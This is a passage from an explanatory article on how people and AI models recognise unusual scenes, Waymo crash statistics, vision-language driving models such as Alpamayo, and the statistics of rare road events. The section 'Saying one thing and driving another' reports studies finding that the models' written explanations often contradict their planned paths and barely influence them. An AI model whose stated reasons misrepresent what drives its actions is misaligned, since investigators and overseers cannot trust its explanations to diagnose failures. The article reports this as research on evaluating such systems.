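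| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose | Unusual pose, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 77% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 40% |
| Vision networks (average of five) | 99.6% | 67.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | 25% |

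People recognised almost everything when they had time to look, but did about as badly as the vision networks when they had only 40 milliseconds. The human advantage therefore depends on processing that continues after the first few hundredths of a second. The five vision networks have no equivalent, because they perform the same fixed sequence of calculations for every image, easy or hard.

This extra processing can't all be deliberate reasoning, because people who saw the image for 150 milliseconds had already recovered most of the loss, and that is too little time to deliberate. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may be collecting more evidence from a noisy signal, or later stages of the visual system may be sending information back to earlier ones. Eye movements and help from other brain regions probably start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds,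 though they could explain some of the rest. The experiment supports a distinction between fast recognition and slower processing, but it doesn't show that the slower part uses the causal models that Lake and colleagues describe.

The choice of images made the gap between the networks and people look larger. Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the unusual poses because those poses had fooled another network, EfficientNet, and used its wrong answer as the alternative name. On those images, the five vision networks scored 54%, barely better than guessing. On poses that EfficientNet had recognised, they scored 80%, still well below people with unlimited time, who were nearly perfect.

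### Similar scores, different mistakes

People with 40 milliseconds and the vision networks had similar error rates, but they tended to fail on different images. To measure this, Ollikka and colleagues used a statistic called error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where two viewers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 70% of the time. By chance, both will be right on 49% of the images and both wrong on 9%, so they will agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. If they agree on 58%, it is zero, and their scores are the only thing they have in common.

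The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. The networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, presumably because its thin legs look like matches. People mostly got it right even in 40 milliseconds, since its overall shape doesn't suggest a matchstick. People failed on a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade, but the networks could use the fine pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that hurried people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, though they note that a proper test would vary texture and shape separately.

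### Newer vision models

Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people with unlimited time, so not all neural networks fail this way. Nobody outside Google knows exactly why it did so well. One possible explanation is that models that handle language receive both names along with the image and can check which fits better, as a person can. But Claude 3 Opus also received both names and scored only 46%. That score is below chance, which may be because any reply other than the two names counted as an error. Differences in training data are another possible explanation for Gemini's result.

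Later studies set different tasks, so their scores can't be compared with those in the table. They suggest that recognising a rotated object and understanding the rotation are separate abilities. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models averaged 84% when asked whether an object had turned, but 39% when asked roughly how far. Guessing would score 33% on the second question, and people scored 89%. The models did even worse when they had to predict how an object would look after a given turn. Commercial models scored higher but showed the same pattern. A driver watching a lorry jackknife has to judge how far the trailer has turned, because the angle determines which lanes it will block.

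In *Front-to-Back* (2026), people and models had to match front and rear views of the same vehicle. When the rear view was small, people were still right 93% of the time, while one model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 39% on cropped images without step-by-step reasoning. On the full images, people took about 8 seconds on the pairs they got right and 20 on the pairs they got wrong, probably because those pairs were harder.

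*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) found that models tended to do worse on geometric concepts that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73). The researchers take this to mean that people work through hard images in steps and the models can't. But people and models also tended to do worse on the same concepts (a correlation of 0.75 between their accuracies), so some of the effect may reflect general difficulty.

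*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) provides the best evidence for the general-learning view. Networks trained on multiple views of natural scenes matched human accuracy at judging three-dimensional shape without any training on the test itself. Their responses also predicted which images people would get wrong and how long people would take. Hansen and colleagues would expect this result, since nobody programmed a theory of shape into the networks. It also fits Alcorn and colleagues' guess that networks needed better information about shape. A test of shape perception can't show whether similar training could teach a network what a police officer wants, which is a much harder question.

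### Surprise behind the wheel

Drivers have limited time to respond. At 40 mph, a car travels about 36 metres in the two seconds that participants in Ollikka and colleagues' study typically took to name an object. How quickly drivers respond depends partly on what they expect, and the idea that people collect evidence before responding helps to explain why.

Suppose a driver brakes once the odds that there is a hazard ahead reach 100 to 1, and each tenth of a second of looking doubles those odds. (The numbers are invented.) After n tenths of a second,

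odds = starting odds × 2ⁿ.

A driver who has already seen brake lights flicker ahead might start at even odds of a hazard and reach the threshold after seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. A driver who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds. If both brake firmly, at 7 m/s², the first stops in about 35 metres and the second in about 53. The second driver is still travelling at 35 mph when passing the place where the first stopped.

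In these terms, a wrong expectation makes the starting odds too low. Someone driving through a green light hardly considers that a car might cross on red, so it takes more evidence to convince them that one is. Looking at a phone stops the evidence from accumulating. Drivers can also look straight at something and fail to see it. At a junction, a driver who is checking for gaps between cars may look towards an approaching motorcycle and still pull out in front of it, because their attention is on the cars and the look adds little or nothing to the odds. Any of these might explain why some drivers passed a stopped school bus in Austin, though others may have seen the signals and ignored them.

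People can compensate for not understanding a scene by slowing down. A driver who halves the car's speed has twice as long to look at the scene before reaching it, and needs a quarter of the distance to brake. The driver only has to sense that something is odd, and can be wrong about what is happening.

Unlike people, software doesn't look away, and it can process dozens of images a second. But more images don't help if the network misreads the hazard the same way each time, as a TaxiNet network did with the painted side marking. Each new image may then halve the estimated odds of a hazard instead of doubling them.

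### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Drivers' attention lapses are common and novel scenes are rare, so software that has no such lapses should crash less often than people overall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested this for Waymo in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities between 2021 and 2024.

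Crashes of automated and human-driven cars were difficult to compare because companies had to report even trivial contact, such as scraping the underside of the car at a parking entrance, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymos without a human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles. The figures for human drivers came from police records for the same areas and years, in which people drove about 222 billion miles.

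Waymo's crash rate works out at 1.28 per million miles, while Smart Cities Dive gives 4.06 for human drivers. Because there were only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 60% to 76%. That range doesn't account for any misjudgements in sorting the reports.

| Comparison | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All four cities | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
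| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The types of crash fit the account of human lapses. The largest reduction was in crashes where the car ran into the vehicle ahead, which a driver can usually avoid by paying attention and keeping a safe distance. The reduction was much smaller for crashes where the car was hit from behind, because the other driver's attention matters more in those. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh noted that Waymo's cars had never run off the road into trees, one of the "things that humans do sometimes".

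Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. That is a larger reduction than the 68% IIHS gives for 2021 to 2024, which Engadget reports as roughly 65% for "last year". Some critics want more testing before anyone certifies such gains. The IIHS study carries more weight because Waymo didn't conduct it, although the researchers still relied on the company's mileage and crash reports.

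### How far the comparison reaches

The benchmark probably understates Waymo's advantage in one respect. Teoh and colleagues counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but only the human crashes that people did report. Many drivers don't report crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums, so the true human rate is higher than 4.06.

Other features of the comparison may favour Waymo. The human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the software is safer than a sober, attentive person. Matching by area and year also doesn't ensure that both groups drove in the same weather or on the same kinds of road. If Waymo avoided heavy rain in those years, as it did in 2026, some of the most dangerous hours would appear only in the human total.

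The result applies only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues also counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but those companies didn't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. IIHS wants better federal data collection, and Teoh and colleagues warn that reading each report by hand won't be feasible as fleets grow.

The data also end in 2024, before the school bus fault, the floods and the freeway closures. Newer crash data would still leave out most of those incidents, and probably many of the injuries to test drivers. Engadget, citing a TechCrunch investigation, reports that dozens of people training Waymo and Zoox vehicles suffered injuries such as sprains and whiplash in 2025. Sudden braking was the most common cause.

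### Fewer crashes, stranger failures

A system can be much safer than people overall and still be worse in unusual scenes, because these make up little of the total mileage. In the invented example below, the software has a quarter of the human crash rate in ordinary driving and ten times the human rate in unusual scenes.

| Driving | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Software crashes per million miles |
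|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Unusual | 0.1% | 20 | 200 |
| All | 100% | 4.02 | 1.20 |

The software has 70% fewer crashes in total, close to the figure IIHS found for Waymo. In 50 million miles, it would have about 60 crashes, ten of them in unusual scenes, while human drivers would have about 200, with only one in an unusual scene. The ten software crashes would probably attract most of the attention, because a driver watching the video would think almost anyone could have avoided them.

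Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by consistent data over millions of miles rather than by a single viral video. He is right about the overall risk, and in the example a city that banned the software would have more crashes. But a video can reveal a fault that an average hides, as the one from Atlanta did. A company can fix that fault without giving up the software's advantage in ordinary driving.

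The overall advantage also depends on how often unusual scenes occur. At the rates in the table, the software stays safer than people until such scenes make up about 1.6% of its miles. A company can keep that share low by suspending service in storms or staying off freeways, and may raise it by expanding into snow or unfamiliar cities. Events outside the company's control can also raise the share suddenly for a whole fleet. During the San Francisco blackout, much of the city became an unusual scene within hours, and an average over years of ordinary driving would have poorly predicted how the cars behaved that evening.

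## Driving models that reason in words

A network trained only on driving recordings has little information for handling a scene that those recordings don't contain. Vision-language models learn from text and images collected across the web, which cover far more kinds of events and include many descriptions and pictures of crashes, roadworks and police officers. Several companies and universities propose to build driving systems on these models, hoping that a car could then reason about a scene absent from its driving data.

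In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a crash that blocks a lane and a car in front that moves into the oncoming lane to get past it. A model with general knowledge could infer that traffic in both directions now shares that lane, and go ahead cautiously. Gao and colleagues add that these models lack experience of controlling a car, so developers still have to connect their knowledge to steering and braking.

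The chip maker NVIDIA offers a family of such models called Alpamayo. In its announcement, NVIDIA (2026) promised the models would help developers build vehicles with "humanlike judgment". Anyone can download them, so outside researchers have been able to test them, which they can't do with Waymo's software.

### From camera images to a planned path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early version, which plans a path in five steps:

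1. The car supplies recent camera images and a record of its own movement.
2. An encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes.
3. The vision-language model writes a short explanation, one token at a time. NVIDIA calls it a Chain of Causation because it links a decision to its causes, such as waiting at a stop sign because two other cars are already in the intersection.
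4. A smaller network, the action expert, outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.
5. A formula for vehicle motion turns these 64 pairs of numbers into a path.

The action expert starts from 64 pairs of random numbers and corrects them in ten steps. If a is the current set of numbers and v the correction that the network calculates, each step is

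new a = a + 0.1 × v(a, images, past movement, explanation).

Different random starts can lead to different paths, such as waiting behind a parked lorry or going round it. The motion formula keeps each path physically consistent. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s with an acceleration of −2 m/s² slows by 0.2 m/s at every step and is down to 2.2 m/s at the end of the path.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert has access to everything the larger model has stored about the scene, including the images. The images can therefore influence the path directly as well as through the explanation.

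### Where the explanations come from

NVIDIA first trained the model on ordinary driving, drawn from 80,000 hours recorded in 25 countries. It then added 700,000 video clips with explanations. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations, and NVIDIA wanted people to verify about a tenth.

A human labeller first watches only the two seconds before the driver acted and lists what might matter. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and records what the driver did, choosing at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list. This order stops labellers from citing later events in an explanation, a sensible precaution against causal confusion, the fault of the network that braked because the brake light was on. The explanations are still guesses, because nobody asked the drivers for their reasons.

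In the last stage of training, the model produces several explanations and paths for the same scene. It receives rewards for an explanation that another AI model grades as close to the reference, for a smooth path near the human driver's, and for agreement between the explanation and the path. The agreement reward is 1 if the path matches the explanation and 0 otherwise. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this stage raised agreement by 37%.

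### NVIDIA's own results

NVIDIA measured what the explanations contributed by training versions of a small model that differed only in the output they were trained to produce. Each version generated six paths per scene, and the score was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six.

| Output | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.83 m | 0.99 m |
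| Manoeuvre and path | 0.82 m | 0.93 m |
| Explanation and path | 0.79 m | 0.87 m |

The explanations cut the error by 5% in ordinary scenes and by almost 13% in difficult ones, where they should help most. Naming the manoeuvres without giving reasons produced about half of the improvement in difficult scenes. The scores overstate the performance of all three versions because they count only the best of six paths, while a car has to follow one path without knowing in advance which is best.

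NVIDIA also tested the model in closed-loop simulation, on 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. Compared with a version that output only a path, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

The newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, is more than three times as large as its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5, but NVIDIA reports only small gains. The path error in difficult scenes fell from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. The closed-loop simulation score, which in *Alpamayo-R1* measures the kilometres driven between incidents, rose from 1.37 to 1.50, but the margins of error overlap. On NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about driving scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502.

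### A thousand unusual scenes in Germany

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo and other models on KITScenes LongTail, a new dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenes. They recorded the scenes over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The scenes include road closures, accidents, construction zones, snow, heavy rain and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each model receives an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and plans the next five seconds.

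Several manoeuvres may be acceptable in the same scene, so Wagner and colleagues compare each plan with three reference paths. The closest reference sets the maximum score:

- 10 for driving like the expert
- 7 for the expert's manoeuvre at the wrong speed
- 4 for a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction
- 1 for leaving the road without crashing
- 0 for a crash

For the top three categories, the score is the maximum multiplied by the plan's similarity to the reference, after a deduction of up to two points for jerky or winding driving. A plan that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed reference scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A smooth plan that matches no reference scores 3.5.

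| Model | Type | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | Predicts future images | 2.74 | 2.5 |
| UniAD | Ordinary end-to-end | 3.29 | 3.5 |
| DMAD | Ordinary end-to-end | 3.52 | 3.5 |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning | 3.13 | 2.5 |
| OneVL | Reasoning | 3.91 | 3.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning | 4.69 | 3.5 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Reasoning | 5.06 | 3.5 |

UniAD's mean of 3.29 is slightly worse than a model would score if all its plans were smooth but matched no reference. Alpamayo 2's mean of 5.06 lies between the scores for ignoring the instruction and for following it at the wrong speed. Wagner and colleagues take means near 4 as a sign that the typical plan is safe but ignores the instruction. The medians suggest instead that many plans match no reference closely, while some match the expert well and raise the mean. An unmatched plan could still be a sensible manoeuvre that nobody had drawn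 as a reference.

The reasoning models generalised better on the whole, but AutoVLA scored below both ordinary end-to-end models. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in size and training data. Some of the scenes are unusual only compared with nuScenes, a standard research dataset recorded mostly by day and at up to about 60 km/h. Night driving and fast overtaking are not rare in Germany, and NVIDIA's training data include European roads.

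Models with no path-planning component provide better evidence for the original proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 4.18, both well above UniAD, although they received only one front-camera image and had to write the path as a list of coordinates. Their developers may have included driving material in the training data, but the models' knowledge of traffic clearly carries over to driving to some extent.

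### Saying one thing and driving another

Wagner and colleagues next compared each model's stated actions with its planned path. In one example, the stated actions were to slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of the lane was closed, but the planned path continued straight at the same speed.

For every scene, software extracted four stated actions from the text, one for speed and one for steering in each of two periods, and checked them against the path. At least one of the four disagreed with the path in 50 to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. The researchers then fed the stated actions into a simple mathematical model of a car to produce a new path that followed the text. The last two columns below compare the scores of the two paths.

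| Model | Scenes where all four actions agree | Model's own path | Path from stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
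| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

For eight of the ten models, the stated actions led to better driving than the path the model planned. When the two differed in score, the path based on the stated actions scored higher 85% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 61% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which planned the best paths and whose stated actions scored higher less than half the time.

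The disagreement rates sound worse than they are, because a scene counts as full agreement only if all four actions match. OneVL's individual actions matched 77% of the time. If the matches were independent, all four would match in 35% of scenes (0.77⁴), close to the 39% in the table. The categories are also narrow. Above 60 km/h, a path that ends 20 centimetres to one side counts as steering, even though the car travels at least 50 metres in the first three-second period.

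The measure may disadvantage Alpamayo more than the other models. NVIDIA trained it to explain only the next decision about speed and steering, whereas Wagner and colleagues look for actions in two successive periods. They prompted the general-purpose models to state all four actions but ran Alpamayo with its usual setup. Their software could also have added to the disagreement by misreading the text, although it recognised 95% of reworded actions in a separate test. These points could explain part of Alpamayo's 86% disagreement, but not why removing its explanations made so little difference.

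### Driving with the explanation removed

If a model's path depends on its explanation, taking the explanation away should make the path worse. Wagner and colleagues tested this with four models. For the two Alpamayo models, they hid the explanation from the action expert but let it keep the images and past movement. They stopped the other two models from generating their reasoning.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
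|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |

Three of the four scored slightly higher without it, and most of the changes were close to the normal variation between runs. Alpamayo 2 is therefore ahead of UniAD for some reason other than the text it writes while driving.

Wagner and colleagues also corrupted Alpamayo's explanations by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At high enough settings, the explanations turned into a jumble of word fragments, symbols and characters from several languages. The agreement between text and path fell sharply, but the driving scores fell much less. The researchers could not run this test fairly on the other two models, because OneVL plans its path before it writes any text and AutoVLA uses the same temperature setting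 for its text and its path.

### Unused knowledge or a separate commentary

These results could mean that the models choose good actions but convert them poorly into coordinates. Wagner and colleagues favour this explanation for the eight models whose stated actions drove better, and describe each as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder". It is plausible for general-purpose models, since writing 25 pairs of coordinates is an awkward way to steer. But the simple car model always produces a smooth, drivable path, which could by itself raise the score of a model that writes coordinates badly. Molmo2-ER, which had the worst paths, gained the most, as either explanation would predict. Running random or constant commands through the same car model would show how much of the gain comes from the smoothing, but the main results include no such comparison.

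The other reading is that the written reasoning is largely separate from what drives the car. This fits Alpamayo much better, because its action expert can work from the images with little use of the text. Alpamayo's stated actions may still be better than their scores suggest, because the car model accepts only five speed commands and five steering commands. Even the expert driver's actions scored just 5.93 after this simplification, so some of Alpamayo's loss could come from converting a precise path into coarse commands.

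The removal test and NVIDIA's finding that explanations improved the paths can both be right. Learning to explain a scene may change how the network processes images, and that benefit would remain when the text is hidden. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NativeDrive*, use a similar idea without written reasoning. They argue that a recorded path is only a short list of numbers and teaches a network little about the layout of a scene. Their model therefore also learns to colour in the road and other road users during training, and skips that task when it drives.

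Whether the explanation affects the car's path matters most after a failure. NVIDIA recommends using the explanations to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. Waymo's recall filings don't identify which of these was at fault, so a reliable record of reasons would be valuable. But if Alpamayo drives much the same with its explanation scrambled, an investigator can't assume that a sensible explanation describes what caused the path. Human drivers also brake before they could put the reason into words, and their later accounts may be wrong too. A stronger test than removing the explanation would be to replace "continue" with "stop" in it and check whether the car stops.

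### Other long-tail tests

Gao and colleagues designed SteerVLA so that its driving depends on what it writes. One model reasons about the scene and writes a detailed instruction, for example to accelerate cautiously while moving slightly left. A second model plans the path from the instruction and the camera image, but does not receive the reasoning. In closed-loop simulation, SteerVLA beat the previous best system by 4.77 points overall and by 8.04 points on 11 types of unusual scenario. The larger gain on unusual scenarios matches the proposal's prediction. However, the researchers picked the 11 types themselves and trained SteerVLA on data from the same simulator, so the scenarios may not have been new to it.

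*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) used a large model to describe the hazards in Waymo's public collection of rare scenes. A small driving model that received these descriptions planned better than recent alternatives. The test was open-loop, and the large model had written the descriptions in advance. On the road, a remote data centre would have to send the descriptions in time to be useful.

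Other results are less favourable. Poutine, a reasoning model, won Waymo's 2025 competition on rare scenes, but when Sun, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt it, their version often introduced new threats. On interPlan, a planner that followed a language model's choice of manoeuvre scored well below a rule-based planner with a wider range of manoeuvres.

### Speed and memory in a vehicle

A language model writes one token at a time while the car keeps moving. If each token took two milliseconds (an invented figure), a 30-token explanation would take 60 milliseconds. Writing the path's 64 pairs of numbers the same way would take 128 more tokens and another 256 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels 4.6 metres. Alpamayo's action expert avoids most of this delay by correcting all 64 pairs together. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a total time from input to path of 99 milliseconds in road tests, during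 which a car at 40 mph travels 1.8 metres.

Images also use many tokens. Seven cameras at 160 tokens per image produce 1,120 tokens for a single moment, and judging movement requires images from several moments. The main experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* used only two front-facing cameras. An alternative encoder combines the images from all the cameras into one three-dimensional description of 288 tokens, regardless of the number of cameras.

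Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 68 gigabytes. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using the model as an offline teacher, whose outputs developers use to train smaller models for the car. So although Alpamayo 2 Super scored best on the German scenes, it is unlikely to be the model that drives the car.

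The smaller model learns by imitating the teacher's labels for scenes that developers have selected. It may pick up some of the teacher's general knowledge, or it may reproduce the teacher's answers only in similar scenes. NVIDIA's results are somewhat encouraging, since Alpamayo 1.5 did almost as well as the much larger model on the company's own tests. But Alpamayo 1.5 still has 10 billion parameters, and the tests don't show how a model trained by the larger one would handle a crash site that neither had seen.

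## Finding rare cases in road miles and driving logs

A company has to find rare scenes before it can train or test its software on them. Test fleets find them by driving until they turn up, which is slow, and driving enough miles to show that a car is safe takes even longer. Companies therefore also search their existing recordings.

### The rule of three

Suppose a certain event has the same small probability F in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance of driving n miles without the event is

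(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF).

After n miles without the event, F could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high. The usual cut-off is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is where nF = 3, and

95% upper bound on F ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, 3 million miles without a crash are enough to claim that a fleet's crash rate is below one per million miles, but not that it is zero.

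In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

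Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them to the public. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. By late 2025, Waymo, which grew out of that project, was driving more than 1.3 million miles every week. At two million miles a week, it would cover 275 million miles in under three years. Waymo can now gather that much evidence, but its cars are already carrying passengers while it does so.

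One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would require driving about 8.8 billion miles and recording about 96 deaths.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based their estimates of billions of miles on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters more for safer cars. The 5 billion miles that RAND estimated for showing a 20% improvement would include about 44 deaths, enough for the bell curve to work reasonably well. The 30 billion miles that Mobileye estimated for a 99.9% improvement would include about a third of one death, which is far too few. The objection doesn't affect the rule of three, which doesn't use the bell curve.

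The assumption that the rate stays the same is a more serious problem. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing surroundings can make this assumption false. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a developer generally shouldn't count miles driven before the last change that could affect safety, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Waymo's school bus fault came from such a change. A software version driven two million miles a week for eight weeks accumulates 16 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on that version's death rate, from those miles alone, is 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate.

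### Once in ten million miles

The same formula gives the chance that a fleet meets a rare event at all. If the event happens once in ten million miles on average, the chance of at least one in m miles is

1 − e^(−m/10,000,000).

| Who is driving | Miles | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 12,000 miles a year for 50 years | 600,000 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Google's test cars, 2009–2015 | 1.3 million | 0.13 | 12% |
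| Waymo's fleet, one week | 2 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| Waymo's fleet, 15 weeks | 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| New York's taxis, one year | 941 million | 94 | Almost 100% |

The taxi mileage comes from *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016), which used the city's 13,437 licensed cabs as a model of a full-scale robotaxi fleet. A fleet of that size would encounter this event nearly twice a week, although most drivers never would. A small test fleet could easily finish its programme without encountering it.

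Real events also come in clusters. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black mention blizzards, wildfires, Halloween costumes and the switch to daylight saving time, each of which affects many cars at once. A fleet may therefore go months without a particular problem and then have hundreds of cases in one evening, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout. Engineers can learn a lot about that blackout from those cases, but much less about how often blackouts happen.

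### Ten kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

Developers fix failures as well as count them, so safety should improve as the miles add up. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that the improvement may be tiny, depending on how many different kinds of dangerous surprise there are.

Imagine two fleets that each have one dangerous surprise per million miles. In fleet A, the surprises come from ten kinds of event, each occurring once in 10 million miles. In fleet B, they come from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Engineers fix every kind perfectly as soon as it has appeared once. If each kind occurs once in M miles, the share of the original danger left after m miles is

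e^(−m/M).

| Miles driven | Danger left in fleet A | Danger left in fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 99.99% |
| 50 million | 0.7% | 99.95% |
| 1 billion | Practically none | 99% |
| 100 billion | Practically none | 37% |

After a billion miles, fleet A's engineers have made ten repairs and eliminated the problem. Fleet B's engineers have made about 995 repairs, and their cars now go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives the same result for fleet B. (His contrasting example has 100 kinds of surprise instead of ten.)

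It is unclear whether real roads resemble fleet B. In his 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", his term for the long tail. Evidence from ordinary software gives some support to the idea that they do. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. They also draw a more hopeful lesson, that ordinary driving finds the frequent faults first and fixing those does the most good. The 2026 recalls include both frequent and rare faults. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, which suggests a common problem worth fixing, whereas Zoox reported only one event like its encounter with smoke.

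The calculation for fleet B also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of event. If each repair also fixed 999 similar kinds, the 100,000 kinds would behave like 100 groups, each appearing once in 100 million miles, and a billion miles of driving would remove nearly all the danger. Koopman's argument therefore depends heavily on how well the software generalises from one repaired case to similar ones. Experiments on learned systems give little reason to rely on such generalisation. For example, extra training images of a runway intersection made one version of TaxiNet worse overall.

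A fix may not even work for the case it was meant for. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a Wired report that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, but calls this speculation.

Koopman's preferred remedy is a car that notices when it is in an unfamiliar situation and reduces the risk, for instance by slowing down or asking a remote assistant. If fleet B's cars could do this safely in half of their surprises, the danger would halve immediately, whereas fixing one kind of surprise at a time would take about 69 billion miles to halve it. This is difficult because, as Koopman acknowledges, learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

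### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Fleets A and B each have one surprise per million miles, but engineers can tell them apart by checking how often the same kind of surprise recurs.

The Good–Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does this by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once. Consider a kind of event that occurs λ times per mile on average. After m miles, the chance that it has appeared exactly once is λm·e^(−λm). The chance that it hasn't appeared at all is e^(−λm), so on average it adds λ·e^(−λm) to the rate of events still unseen. The first expression is m times the last one. This holds for every kind, common or rare, so adding them up gives

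rate of unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / miles driven.

After 30 million miles, each fleet has had about 30 surprises. Engineers have to keep counting repeats, even of kinds they have already fixed. In fleet A, only one or two kinds will have appeared exactly once, so the estimated rate of unseen kinds is about 0.05 per million miles. In fleet B, almost every surprise will be the only one of its kind, so the estimate is about one per million miles, which means nearly all the danger comes from kinds nobody has seen.

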